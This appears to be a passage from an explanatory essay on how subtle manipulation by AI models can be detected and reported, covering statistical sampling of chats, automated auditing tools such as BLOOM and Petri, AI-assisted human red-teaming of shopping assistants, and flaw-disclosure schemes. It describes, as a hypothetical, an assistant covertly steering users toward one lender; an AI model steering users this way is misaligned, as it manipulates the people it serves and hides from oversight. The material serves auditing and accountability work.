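Some behaviour can't be detected from a single chat. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two equally good lenders to 55 per cent of users and the other to 45 per cent. Each user sees one sensible recommendation and has no reason to complain, so grouping complaints would not reveal the imbalance. A random sample of 10,000 donated chats would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, which would make the imbalance obvious. Investigators therefore need ordinary conversations as well as suspicious ones to find this kind of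 steering.

### What automated audits add

Automated auditing avoids some of these problems because it needs no private conversations and can repeat a test as often as the budget allows. In BLOOM, the method that Skapars and Manino extended, a person describes an unwanted behaviour in a sentence. A language model then invents relevant situations, plays the user and scores the tested model's replies. The extension found more of the unwanted behaviour in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours.

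It did this partly by steering the tested models towards the behaviour, so the results show what a model can plausibly produce, not how often users will encounter it. BLOOM also needs someone to describe the behaviour first, which users can help with. One of the eight behaviours was a fixation on goblins, which ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's staff had noticed before anyone wrote a test for it. Another tool, Petri, searches in a more open-ended way, but Park and colleagues warn that automated auditors may share the blind spots of the models they test.

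Park's team combined the two approaches. They asked 71 people to look for failures in shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents that suggested tests, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents' help, the average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. However, people often accepted the agents' judgments and drafts with few changes, and the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. A report that a person has only approved is less valuable as an independent check, because people were involved mainly to supply judgments that AI could not.

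The researchers also interviewed four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know what the audit had covered, whether the agents were reliable and whether a successful attack could be repeated after a fix. Most user complaints today include none of this information.

### Where a report can go

Security researchers report software faults through an established procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a fault tells the company privately, gives it time to respond and then makes the fault public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a similar procedure for flaws in machine-learning models, including ones that are not security holes. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and better ways to share reports between companies.

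*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute such reports. Each report would carry tags, so that Meta could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model and a government agency could subscribe to all those about cybersecurity. Sharing matters because the same flaw can affect several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a new reporting system, describes the existing ones as fragmented.

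Manipulation does not fit the security procedure neatly. A security researcher can often demonstrate a fault with one working attack, but evidence of steering may consist of 30 biased recommendations in 50 trials. A period of secrecy stops criminals from exploiting a security hole before the company fixes it, but it is harder to justify for a biased assistant, because users who know about the bias can protect themselves straight away.

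The proposed forms ask for details that ordinary users may not have. One form, in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), has fields for the model's name and version, its known safeguards, the tools connected to it and the number of people affected. When OpenAI was quietly switching models in September 2025, a ChatGPT subscriber could easily have named the wrong model. Companies have the records, so they could fill in much of this automatically when a user reports a message.

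A more basic problem is that the feedback forms inside the products may not offer a suitable option for reporting manipulation. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that multiple-choice feedback always covered quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products had a separate "Report" option that users might not think to look for. A person who felt manipulated might therefore choose "tone" or give up, and her complaint would not be grouped with others about the same behaviour.

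Some users who complain get little help. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companions said that when they reported harm, platforms deflected, blamed them or didn't reply. The most detailed account came from one person, so the study can't show how common this is.

Regulators have often stepped in only after a complaint drew attention, as with the Apple Card and TikTok. If reports carried a tag for manipulation, a consumer protection agency could notice similar complaints accumulating before they made the news and ask the company to rerun the conversations while the model was still in use.
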